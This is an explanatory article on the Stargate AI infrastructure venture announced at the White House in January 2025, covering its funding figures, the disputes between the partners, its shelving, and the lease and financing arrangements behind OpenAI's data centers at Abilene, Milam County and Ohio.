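# The Stargate joint venture: private AI infrastructure with a president's backing

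## What was announced at the White House in January 2025

Stargate is a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States. Its four investors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor; Oracle, an American database and cloud-computing company; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. President Donald Trump presented the plan at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, with the leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle beside him. They announced a joint venture, Stargate LLC. OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for its data-center projects in general, most of which the joint venture does not own.

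Training the most capable AI models requires enormous computing power, or "compute". A plan of this size therefore raises questions about money, but also about who owns the compute, who decides how it is used, and whether a president's endorsement changes either.

### Chips, power and money

The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Most of that hardware is graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Companies use them to try out ideas, train models, and run the finished models for customers.

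AI companies want more of these chips because models built with more compute have so far been better. OpenAI (2019) credited deep neural networks combined with growing computational power for yearly advances since 2012, from image recognition through board games to writing text. Larger models and more users both increase demand for the chips.

The supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so the industry measures its sites in watts. A conventional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, while a large one for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or ten times 100 megawatts, and is about the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). The largest sites are now reaching a gigawatt. In Epoch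 AI's *AI energy use*, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier calculate that the record power draw of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, shows how chips, power and money relate. The Abilene estimates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements up to November 2026. Abilene's chip counts are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The last row is a projection from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts actual chips.

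| | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building at Abilene | 127,000 H100-equivalents | 103 MW for the computers | $3.9 billion |
| All eight buildings | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | 824 MW for the computers | $31.2 billion |
| Leading AI supercomputer in 2030, if trends hold | 2 million chips | 9 GW | $200 billion for hardware |

The 824 megawatts are "IT capacity", the part of the supply that reaches the computers. The whole campus has a power capacity of 1.2 GW, according to *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025). The difference covers cooling, other equipment and spare margin. According to another Epoch AI study, *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Abilene will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's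 leading model of 2023.

Abilene costs roughly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. At that price, the $100 billion announced at the White House would buy about 2.6 GW, and the $500 billion would buy about 13 GW, or sixteen times Abilene's capacity. These are rough estimates, since chip generations and prices change from year to year.

Private companies were already spending on this scale. Stargate's $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, comes to $125 billion a year. The capital expenditure of five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and the agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. By the time of the announcement, companies also owned a growing share of AI computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, their share of the total performance of AI supercomputers rose quickly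 as these systems turned from scientific tools into industrial machines, while the share of governments and universities shrank. About 75% of the performance in the paper's dataset was in the United States and 15% in China.

### The supercomputer plan of 2024

OpenAI began by renting its computing power. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's models ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

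The name Stargate became public in March 2024 as the name of a Microsoft project. Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI executives were planning a supercomputer in the United States with millions of specialized chips, at a cost of perhaps $100 billion, and that Microsoft would probably pay for it. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) described Stargate as the fifth phase in a series of machines, planned to start work in 2028 after a smaller fourth-phase machine around 2026. Total expenses might exceed $115 billion, more than triple Microsoft's capital spending the year before. The machine might have drawn up to 5 GW by 2030, according to Maginative's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plan $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer*, and the executives discussed nuclear power as a source. Microsoft did not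 comment directly on the report.

If Microsoft had paid for this machine, it still might not have controlled the technology developed on it. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft's $100 billion 'Stargate' OpenAI supercomputer AI's 'Star Wars' moment?*, pointed to a clause in the partnership at the time that let Microsoft sell OpenAI's technology only until it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's board decided when that had happened. Microsoft would therefore have wanted a model good enough to sell but not so capable that the board would declare it AGI.

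OpenAI was running short of computing capacity. In June 2024 Oracle (2024) announced that it would supply some, as an extension of Microsoft's platform. OpenAI said it still trained its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, The Decoder reported. OpenAI was originally going to use the Abilene site through Microsoft too. According to Raffetto, Crusoe, a data-center builder, was to lease the site to Oracle, Oracle would sublease it to Microsoft, and Microsoft would let OpenAI use it. By the end of the year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still not getting enough servers from Microsoft to stay ahead of rivals, Aaron Holmes and colleagues wrote in The Information.

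A change to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, made in time for the White House event, released OpenAI from this dependence. That day, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that its exclusivity on new computing capacity had become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI building its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI's programming interface, through which other businesses reach its models, stayed exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. OpenAI (2025) reported that in October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could serve all its products from any cloud.

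This is the most important document of 21 January 2025 for the question of who decides how compute is used. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to build elsewhere, and neither company's statement mentions needing the government's consent.

### Preparations before the election

At the ceremony, all three executives credited Trump with making the project possible. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, gave him the most credit, telling him, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won."

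Work on the first site, in Abilene, began before the November 2024 election, so the result did not prompt it. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to the end of May 2024. On 15 October, three weeks before the vote, Crusoe and two investment firms announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to build a Texas campus for up to 100,000 chips, which SiliconANGLE's *Crusoe's $3.4B joint venture to build AI data center campus* (2024) reported that day.

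The larger four-way venture is harder to date. *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, a February 2025 New York Times article by Kang and Metz, reports that it had been "in the works for months" and that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. Altman, a longtime Democratic donor, had begun working his way into Trump's circle before the election, with help from Son and Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman and a Trump ally. Days before the inauguration, Altman spoke with Trump by phone for 25 minutes. Three people familiar with the call said he told Trump that the industry would reach AGI during the coming administration, and that the partners had completed a $100 billion deal to get there ahead of Chinese competitors.

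Son may still be right, since SoftBank may have settled its own share, or the headline sum, only after November. But the executives' thanks are weak evidence that Trump brought the venture about, because they were thanking him to his face at an event they had arranged partly to please him. Fortune (2025) wrote the next day that it was "not entirely clear" what part Trump and his team had played in assembling the venture.

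Altman had his own reason to want Trump's support. Elon Musk, who had once fought him for control of OpenAI, was suing the company, ran a competitor, and had become one of Trump's closest advisers. The Information presented the deal as a possible solution to both Altman's shortage of servers and the threat from Musk.

### The figures and the division of roles

Shortly after 5 p.m. in the Roosevelt Room, Trump introduced Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). Ellison, Son and Altman spoke after him.

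Trump presented the $500 billion as a minimum, while the companies described it as a target. Son said that they would start deploying $100 billion immediately, "with a goal of" reaching $500 billion within four years, and so within Trump's term. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI's written statement, which SoftBank co-signed, says the new company "intends to invest" the $500 billion. The statement promised more jobs than Trump did, hundreds of thousands of them, but gave no date.

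Speakers also disagreed about how the sum related to earlier pledges, and nobody in the room reconciled their accounts. Son described the $500 billion as an increase on the $100 billion he had promised Trump in December, which Trump had asked him to raise to $200 billion. A few minutes later, Trump counted Stargate as an addition to Son's separate pledge of $100 billion to $200 billion.

OpenAI and SoftBank set out the roles in writing:

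- SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would provide the first equity, meaning money in return for a share of ownership. The statement gave no split.
- SoftBank would have "financial responsibility", and Son would chair the company.
- OpenAI would have "operational responsibility".
- Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI would be the first technology partners. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would build and run the computing system together.

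The partners also said in the statement that the company would build "new AI infrastructure for OpenAI". They promised a capability that would protect the national security of America and its allies, but the statement gave no public body a seat, a share or a claim on computing time. They wrote that they were looking at further sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", which implied that the paperwork was incomplete, although Son had just told the president that they had signed the day before.

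Ellison's account of the building work was also inaccurate. He said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Texas and that the number would grow to twenty. *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025) repeated the figures that evening. The first phase at Abilene had two buildings totaling 980,000 square feet. Raffetto reported the official start of work on six more in March 2025.

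### What the president promised and what he supplied

Trump mainly promised to help the project move quickly and get electricity. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, because the companies would have to produce a great deal of power, and he would make it easy for them to generate it at their own sites. He later said, "we're going to make it as easy as it can be". He did not say which law he would use, which agency would act or when.

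A reporter then asked whether Trump would rescind an order on federal land that Joe Biden had signed days before leaving office. Biden's order was meant to open federal sites to private data centers and clean-energy plants and to speed up permits and grid connections (Fortune, 2025). "No, I wouldn't do that," Trump answered, adding that he would like to see federal land opened for data centers. Keeping Biden's order in place was the most specific commitment of the afternoon.

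The day before the announcement, Trump had declared a national energy emergency, which he described at the event as a way to drill for more oil and gas and bring prices down. The declaration covered the whole country's energy supply, so Stargate could expect to benefit along with everyone else. Nolan (2025) wrote in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* that executive orders to secure power for the new data centers were likely, and orders did follow later.

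On 21 January the president hosted the announcement and promised that the government would be helpful. Neither the transcript nor the companies' statement mentions a federal grant, loan, guarantee or purchase contract for Stargate, or an order signed for it. Nolan described the first $100 billion as private capital.

The president's backing tied his administration's prestige to the project's success and showed every federal official that he favored it. But it was uncertain whether he could deliver, because some of the obstacles were outside his control. Just Security, a legal journal, noted that some communities had been resisting data centers over their use of electricity and water, and left open whether the administration would manage to overcome the obstacles.

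The president also asked for nothing in return, at least in public. A few minutes after presenting Stargate, he took a question about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which needed a federal permit to keep operating in the United States. Trump proposed that a buyer give the United States half of the company in exchange for the permit, reasoning that the business was worthless without one. He asked Ellison, who thought it sounded like a good deal. So Trump was already considering that Washington might take a stake in a technology company in exchange for its cooperation, but he did not propose this for the $500 billion venture whose founders were standing next to him.

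### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Within two days of the announcement, The Telegraph called Stargate "America's $500bn Manhattan project" in a headline, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked whether it was America's AI Manhattan Project or a costly dead end. Stargate resembles the Manhattan Project in its size, the belief that its technology will be decisive, and the presence of a foreign rival. Trump named China as the competitor and said the money would normally have gone there.

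The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on ownership. The US Army directed that project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Taxpayers funded it, companies such as DuPont worked as contractors, and the government owned the bombs. Stargate's investors would own their company, and OpenAI would use what the company built.

Kahn had compared the 2024 plan to a different precedent, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 project for a missile shield in space. Many analysts believe that its projected cost helped convince Soviet leaders that they could not keep up, although the United States never built the system. Kahn suggested that a $100 billion supercomputer might discourage rival companies and countries in the same way. This comparison fits Stargate better because it depends on the effect of a very large sum of money, not on who runs the program.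 Kahn still saw a difference, since China now faced the prospect of four or five such machines in America within five years, "all at no direct cost to the U.S. government".

Some AGI scenarios, which are detailed stories with specific dates about how AGI might arrive, take the Manhattan Project comparison more literally than the headlines did. In them, the government combines the compute of several AI companies and decides who may use it. In January 2025, a president publicly backed a large private compute project, which raises the question of whether the United States moved any closer to a government project of this kind.

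## What became of the joint venture

Stargate LLC's partners spent much of 2025 arguing about how the venture should work, and by early 2026 they had set it aside. It never owned OpenAI's data centers. OpenAI's American projects under the Stargate name now depend mainly on separate deals with Oracle and with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops power plants and data centers.

### The company as designed

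The partners did not publish the ownership split. The known figures come from The Information, which reported what Altman told colleagues the day after the White House event. OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and OpenAI would hold 40% of the company, according to a Reuters summary in the New Straits Times, *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (2025). Altman's remarks implied that SoftBank would also hold 40%. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

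Oracle and MGX would add $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. Some accounts give $7 billion each, but the combined figure fits the ownership stakes a little better, because $19 billion is 42% of a $45 billion total and 37% of a $52 billion one. On the combined figure, the venture still had to raise another $55 billion of the first $100 billion, much of it by borrowing.

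Although SoftBank was to raise the money and Son was to chair the company, Altman told colleagues that the venture would act as an extension of OpenAI. If votes were proportional to shares, neither OpenAI nor SoftBank could have outvoted the other without support from the smaller investors. The venture therefore depended on the two agreeing on where to build and whose sites to use, and they soon disagreed about both.

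### Six months without a data center deal

In March 2025 Ellison told analysts that Oracle had not yet signed any Stargate contract but that he expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. Three months later Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that the venture was "not formed yet", as Siegler recalled that July in *'Stargate' Gazing*. But she also said that some of Oracle's business with OpenAI was already "part of our future very much so", according to Asianet Newsable. Her statements are some of the best evidence about the venture because she ran one of its four founding companies and was speaking on the record.

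In July, Eliot Brown and Berber Jin reported in The Wall Street Journal that Stargate had yet to complete a deal for a single data center. They called it a "newly formed company", which seems to contradict Catz. Both descriptions were probably fair. The partners had registered Stargate LLC in Delaware, but registering a company does not give it money, contracts or staff.

According to people familiar with the matter, Son and Altman disagreed about crucial terms, including where to build. One complication was how many data centers to put on sites connected with the developer SB Energy. SoftBank stood to gain from those sites both as an investor in Stargate and as SB Energy's backer. Siegler thought it unsurprising that a company putting up most of the money would want to bring in its other businesses. Bloomberg had also reported in May that SoftBank's financing talks were running into problems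 amid uncertainty over tariffs.

The partners cut their near-term plan from an immediate $100 billion deployment to one small data center by the end of 2025, probably in Ohio, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*.

While the dispute continued, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of new capacity in the same week as the Journal's report and called the deal a milestone for Stargate. OpenAI acknowledged that SoftBank was not financing any of it.

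The partners told the Journal in a joint statement that they were "moving at hyperscale and speed", and Altman, appearing by video at a SoftBank event, called the relationship a "wonderful partnership". Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) quoted a staff memo in which he said he expected the Oracle deal to take OpenAI past the $500 billion commitment. These replies were about how much capacity OpenAI was securing and did not identify a data center deal that the joint company had closed.

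### OpenAI tries to build alone

OpenAI would have preferred to own its data centers rather than depend on cloud companies, an arrangement that can cost more in the long run. After the three-way talks stalled, it tried to build its own, but lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. This account comes from The Information's February 2026 report, as retold in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*.

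The president's endorsement did not solve this problem. The lenders still had to judge whether OpenAI could repay them, and Trump had not announced a federal guarantee in case it could not.

OpenAI then went back to its partners one at a time. Under its deal with OpenAI, Oracle borrows the money and leases capacity, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Stargate has been a chaotic mess*. If a site runs late or over budget, both companies pay part of the extra cost, and both gain from any savings.

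The deal with SoftBank took longer. OpenAI had put a planned data center of about a gigawatt in Texas on hold while it negotiated with Oracle. When it returned to the site, it brought in SoftBank, and the two companies competed for control. They settled only after a very long meeting at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. SoftBank would develop and own the site, and OpenAI would control the design and lease the site long-term.

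OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that SB Energy would build and operate a 1.2 GW data center in Milam County, Texas, and that OpenAI would lease it. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy. The companies called their partnership "non-exclusive", so OpenAI can use other builders and SB Energy can take other customers.

OpenAI therefore owns part of SB Energy, its landlord. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares on set terms, in return for becoming the main tenant in Milam County, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. The warrants effectively lower OpenAI's rent and give it a reason to want SB Energy's share price to rise.

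SoftBank has become a user of compute as well as a supplier. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SB Energy named SoftBank as the customer of a smaller campus near Austin, Texas, and OpenAI as the customer in Milam County and at a much larger site in Ohio (Four Points News, *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, 2026).

OpenAI is relying on SB Energy, which began in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and turned to AI data centers only in 2025. The company had no data center in operation when it filed its IPO prospectus, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

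### The company's status since

The Information reported that by February 2026 the joint venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centers. The publication cited three people involved in the venture, which it called a "shelved idea". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. Anissa Gardizy wrote in The Information that people in the data-center industry, even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was more a "vibe" than a master plan.

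In March OpenAI reorganized its Stargate staff into three groups, one to design data centers, one to handle deals with cloud providers and chip suppliers, and one to oversee the facilities. Sachin Katti, a former Intel executive, leads them, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. OpenAI now has its own departments to manage contracts with other companies, instead of operating a shared company.

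That spring, the Financial Times concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom may have had grievances against OpenAI. But the deals the companies have announced fit the insiders' account, since Stargate LLC is not the owner, borrower or tenant in any of them.

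The partners do not appear to have revived or formally dissolved the company since, and their later deals have been made without it. In August 2026 SB Energy announced that it would build, own and operate the Ohio campus on federal land under a 20-year lease to OpenAI (SB Energy, 2026). In November, after raising $20bn, Oracle said that its own contract with OpenAI was fully funded (Dina, 2026).

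OpenAI settled on renting after lenders had turned it down, though it presents renting as a choice. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. Her explanation is at best partial, but there is a good case for renting. A company whose needs change quickly may not want to own buildings that take years to finish. Katti made a similar point when he contrasted a three-year construction cycle with needs that change "every three months".

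OpenAI had wanted commitments for 10 GW through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, but it fell short, according to The Decoder. It made up the difference with Amazon, Google and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras. The change of plan left OpenAI renting from Amazon and Google, which compete with it for AI customers.

### The two meanings of "Stargate"

In January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank used the name Stargate for "a new company". By that July OpenAI was using it much more broadly, and on 23 September a joint statement by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank called Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025).

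"Stargate" can refer to Stargate LLC, the shelved company, or to the data-center projects that OpenAI labels Stargate, whoever owns them. The two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, an Oracle executive who says Stargate is running in Texas and an insider who says in the same month that it has no employees can both be right.

OpenAI applied the name Stargate, a trademark SoftBank owns, to projects that the joint venture had not started. It called the Abilene site "Stargate I", although work there began before OpenAI was involved. It also gave the name to a data center in Denton, Texas, which it had agreed to use in a March 2025 deal that did not include SoftBank.

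The new meaning made the January promise much easier to keep. The original statement was about what one company intended to invest, but in September the partners counted Abilene, three new Oracle sites, a possible expansion near Abilene, two SoftBank sites and projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Together these came to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years, and the partners said they were "ahead of schedule". These plans do not show that the four investors had raised that sum for their joint company. MGX, one of the four, does not appear in the September statement.

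The partners continued to associate the project with the president. Two months after the Journal described its slow start, they credited Trump's leadership and his administration's policies with making it advance "more quickly than expected". By then, the president's endorsement applied to any project OpenAI chose to call Stargate, rather than to the company he had introduced.

### Who controls the compute at Abilene

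Abilene is the clearest place to see how the Oracle arrangement works, because it was the first site to open.

Neither Oracle nor OpenAI owns the campus. Oracle's landlord is Crusoe's joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure.

Oracle probably owns most of the chips. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle planned to buy up to $40 billion worth of Nvidia processors for the site, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which suggested that Oracle might be splitting the cost. Oracle declined to comment. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reports that Catz told analysts the following month that most of Oracle's capital spending went on equipment that earns revenue rather than on land or buildings. Oracle was also delivering the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, according to the September statement.

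Oracle runs the computers at Abilene as part of its cloud service. OpenAI has used them since at least September 2025 to train models and run finished ones. So OpenAI decides which models to train there, but it doesn't own the buildings or, most likely, the chips.

Each company can also refuse some things to the next:

- **OpenAI can decline more space.** In March 2026 it walked away from an expansion at Abilene that it had been developing with Oracle and Crusoe. Katti said that OpenAI "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".
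- **Oracle can decline to build.** Catz told analysts that it does not do so without orders for the capacity. As the operator, Oracle could also physically cut OpenAI off. Whether it has the right to do so, for instance over unpaid bills, depends on a contract that the companies have not published.
- **Oracle may be able to hold back payments to a developer.** It took a step toward this in New Mexico, where a Blue Owl subsidiary is building another campus with Oracle as its main tenant. In September 2026 Oracle served notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle was seeking to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target, and was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle said the project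 was on schedule, and Blue Owl said that the notice did not change the financial commitments.

Microsoft no longer has its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new capacity. SoftBank has no direct role at Abilene, although it has influence as a large investor in OpenAI. Stargate LLC has no role there either.

Trump is not a party to these leases and service contracts. Any power he has over the Abilene site comes from federal law, as it would at a U.S. data center he had not backed.

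OpenAI has a stronger position in Milam County, where it controls the design and leases directly from SB Energy rather than through Oracle. But SB Energy will own and operate the site, so even there OpenAI did not get the ownership it had wanted.

| | Design of January 2025 | Arrangement of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What "Stargate" means | A new company | OpenAI's label for its data-center projects |
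| Who owns the sites | Stargate LLC, with OpenAI and SoftBank holding about 40% each | Separate developers, including Crusoe's joint venture and SB Energy |
| Who raises the money | SoftBank takes the lead | Oracle and the developers, deal by deal |
| Who operates them | OpenAI | Oracle runs the computers at Abilene; SB Energy is to operate Milam County |
| Who uses the compute | OpenAI | OpenAI, as a cloud customer or tenant |
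| Who settles disputes | The partners, under Son as chairman | The two parties to each contract |

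## How the data centers are paid for

On the night of the White House announcement, Elon Musk replied on X to OpenAI's post about Stargate, "They don't actually have the money." He added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", without naming his source. Altman answered the next day that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, where work was under way. When reporters asked Trump about the dispute, he said that he didn't know whether the partners had the money but hoped they did, and that the government was putting up none of it.

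Musk was right that the joint venture did not yet have the money. Altman told colleagues that the partners still had to raise more than half of the first $100 billion. The Abilene site was weak evidence against Musk's claim, because other companies owned it and had raised their own money for it.

But Musk also implied that the lack of cash would stop the project, and it didn't. Developers rarely pay for a large data center with money they already have. They borrow against a tenant's promise to pay rent, so they need lenders to believe the tenant will pay.

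### From OpenAI's promise to a bank loan

The details differ from site to site, but the money usually moves in this order:

1. OpenAI signs a long contract. It either leases a site from a developer or buys computing from a cloud company such as Oracle, which leases the site itself.
2. The developer puts in some of its own money and takes the signed lease to lenders.
3. The lenders pay for most of the "land, power and shell", meaning the ground, the electrical supply and the building without its computers. This is project finance: the lenders expect repayment from the rent on that one project, and usually hold the lease and the buildings as security.
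4. Oracle, OpenAI or another company buys or leases the chips, with separate financing.
5. When the computers are ready, OpenAI starts to pay.

The last two steps carry much of the risk. In Ohio, where SB Energy is developing OpenAI's largest planned campus, OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available (OpenAI 2026). Until then, the developer and its lenders spend money without receiving rent. OpenAI plans to cover its payments from revenue and "capital raised from investors", so some of the rent depends on investors continuing to buy its shares.

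SB Energy expects to fund the Ohio campus with equity first, then with project-finance loans and perhaps bonds, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). The $33 billion gas plant planned for the campus has separate financing from Japan.

Chips need their own financing because they cost more than the buildings and become outdated much sooner. A lender can spread a building loan over 15 or 20 years, but a tenant may replace the chips several times in that period. When the Ohio deal was under negotiation, the lease and some construction costs came to about $250 billion, and chips could have pushed the total above $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026).

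Most lenders would be comfortable with this arrangement if the tenant were Microsoft, but OpenAI has large losses and no investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. A company with better credit therefore has to stand between OpenAI and the lenders. Oracle does this at Abilene, and Nvidia does it in Ohio.

### Abilene: a loan against Oracle's rent

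Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure had raised $15 billion for Abilene's eight buildings by May 2025. JPMorgan Chase provided most of the debt, in two loans totaling $9.6 billion, the Financial Times reported that month. Crusoe and Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion in cash. Debt therefore covered nearly two-thirds of the cost.

Oracle agreed to lease the campus for 15 years, so repayment of JPMorgan's loans depends on rent from Oracle, a large public company with decades of profits, and only indirectly on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped buying computing from Oracle, Oracle would normally still owe rent to Crusoe's joint venture. The venture's owners would lose money only if Oracle also stopped paying, and their $5 billion would absorb losses before the bank's loans did.

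Oracle also plans to buy up to $40 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, which would be more than two and a half times the cost of the buildings. Together the two sums are well above Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the whole campus, and the published figures do not explain the gap. On either estimate, the company that pays for the chips has much more at stake than the bank that lent for the buildings.

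None of this money came from Stargate LLC. When Altman invited Musk to see the site in January 2025, the building project there had lenders, but they had backed a different group of companies, and did so because Oracle was the tenant.

### Oracle's contract and its borrowing

In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's revenue in its 2025 financial year. The payments would presumably start lower and rise as new sites opened.

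Oracle has to spend before OpenAI pays it. It sold $18 billion of bonds that same month, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it by issuing shares and similar securities. In November 2026 Oracle said the OpenAI contract was fully funded, meaning that Oracle had arranged the money to build what it promised. OpenAI still has to earn or raise the money to pay for it.

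Oracle also faces a risk because its leases last longer than its contract with OpenAI. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of future lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, and generally for terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract lasts about five years. Some of the leases are for other customers, but unless OpenAI renews or another customer takes the space, Oracle could find itself in the early 2030s with a decade of rent left to pay on buildings designed for OpenAI.

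By the autumn of 2025 the rating agencies Moody's and S&P both had a negative outlook on Oracle, meaning they might downgrade its credit rating. Developers borrow against Oracle's leases, so doubts about Oracle make their loans more expensive as well.

### How SoftBank raised its share

SoftBank was supposed to have financial responsibility for the joint venture. It has mostly paid for shares in OpenAI instead.

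In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which other investors would provide $10 billion. SoftBank completed its part that December. To raise the cash, it sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, sold shares in the phone company T-Mobile, and borrowed against its holding in the chip designer Arm. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI another $30 billion.

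Musk's figure of "well under $10B" may have been accurate for the cash SoftBank had set aside in January 2025, but he underestimated how much it could raise. SoftBank delivered about $30 billion within a year. Altman was right that the money would come, though SoftBank had to sell other investments and borrow to provide it.

SoftBank now depends on OpenAI both as a large shareholder and as the controlling owner of SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio and Milam County. Some of the cash SoftBank invests in OpenAI could eventually return to its subsidiary as rent. If OpenAI did badly, SoftBank's shares in it would lose value and SB Energy's main tenant would be in trouble at the same time. SoftBank also has less room for error than Oracle, since S&P rated SoftBank's debt just below investment grade in 2025.

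SB Energy also planned to raise money from the public. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

### Chip suppliers as financiers

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all signed agreements to supply OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, and two of them offered it money or shares.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, acknowledged that December that the two companies had still not signed a final agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI alongside SoftBank and Amazon.

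AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants as it buys up to 6 GW of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain levels. OpenAI can sell the shares to pay for the chips, so in effect AMD's shareholders are giving it a discount. Broadcom agreed to supply 10 GW of chips that OpenAI would design, in a deal that included no investment or shares.

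Critics call this kind of finance circular. A supplier gives a customer money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the sale as revenue. Investors may then mistake the supplier's own money for outside demand. The companies also become more likely to fail together. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described worries that such deals could create risks for the financial system. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5% by late morning that day.

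Nvidia's arrangements go well beyond OpenAI. In its August 2026 quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Nvidia (2026) disclosed $36 billion of agreements with companies that rent out AI computing. These companies buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent computing from them if they can't find better-paying customers. Nvidia had also spent $42 billion in six months on shares in other companies, and had committed to invest another $25 billion. The same month, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure, though Nvidia noted that the parties still had to sign definitive agreements.

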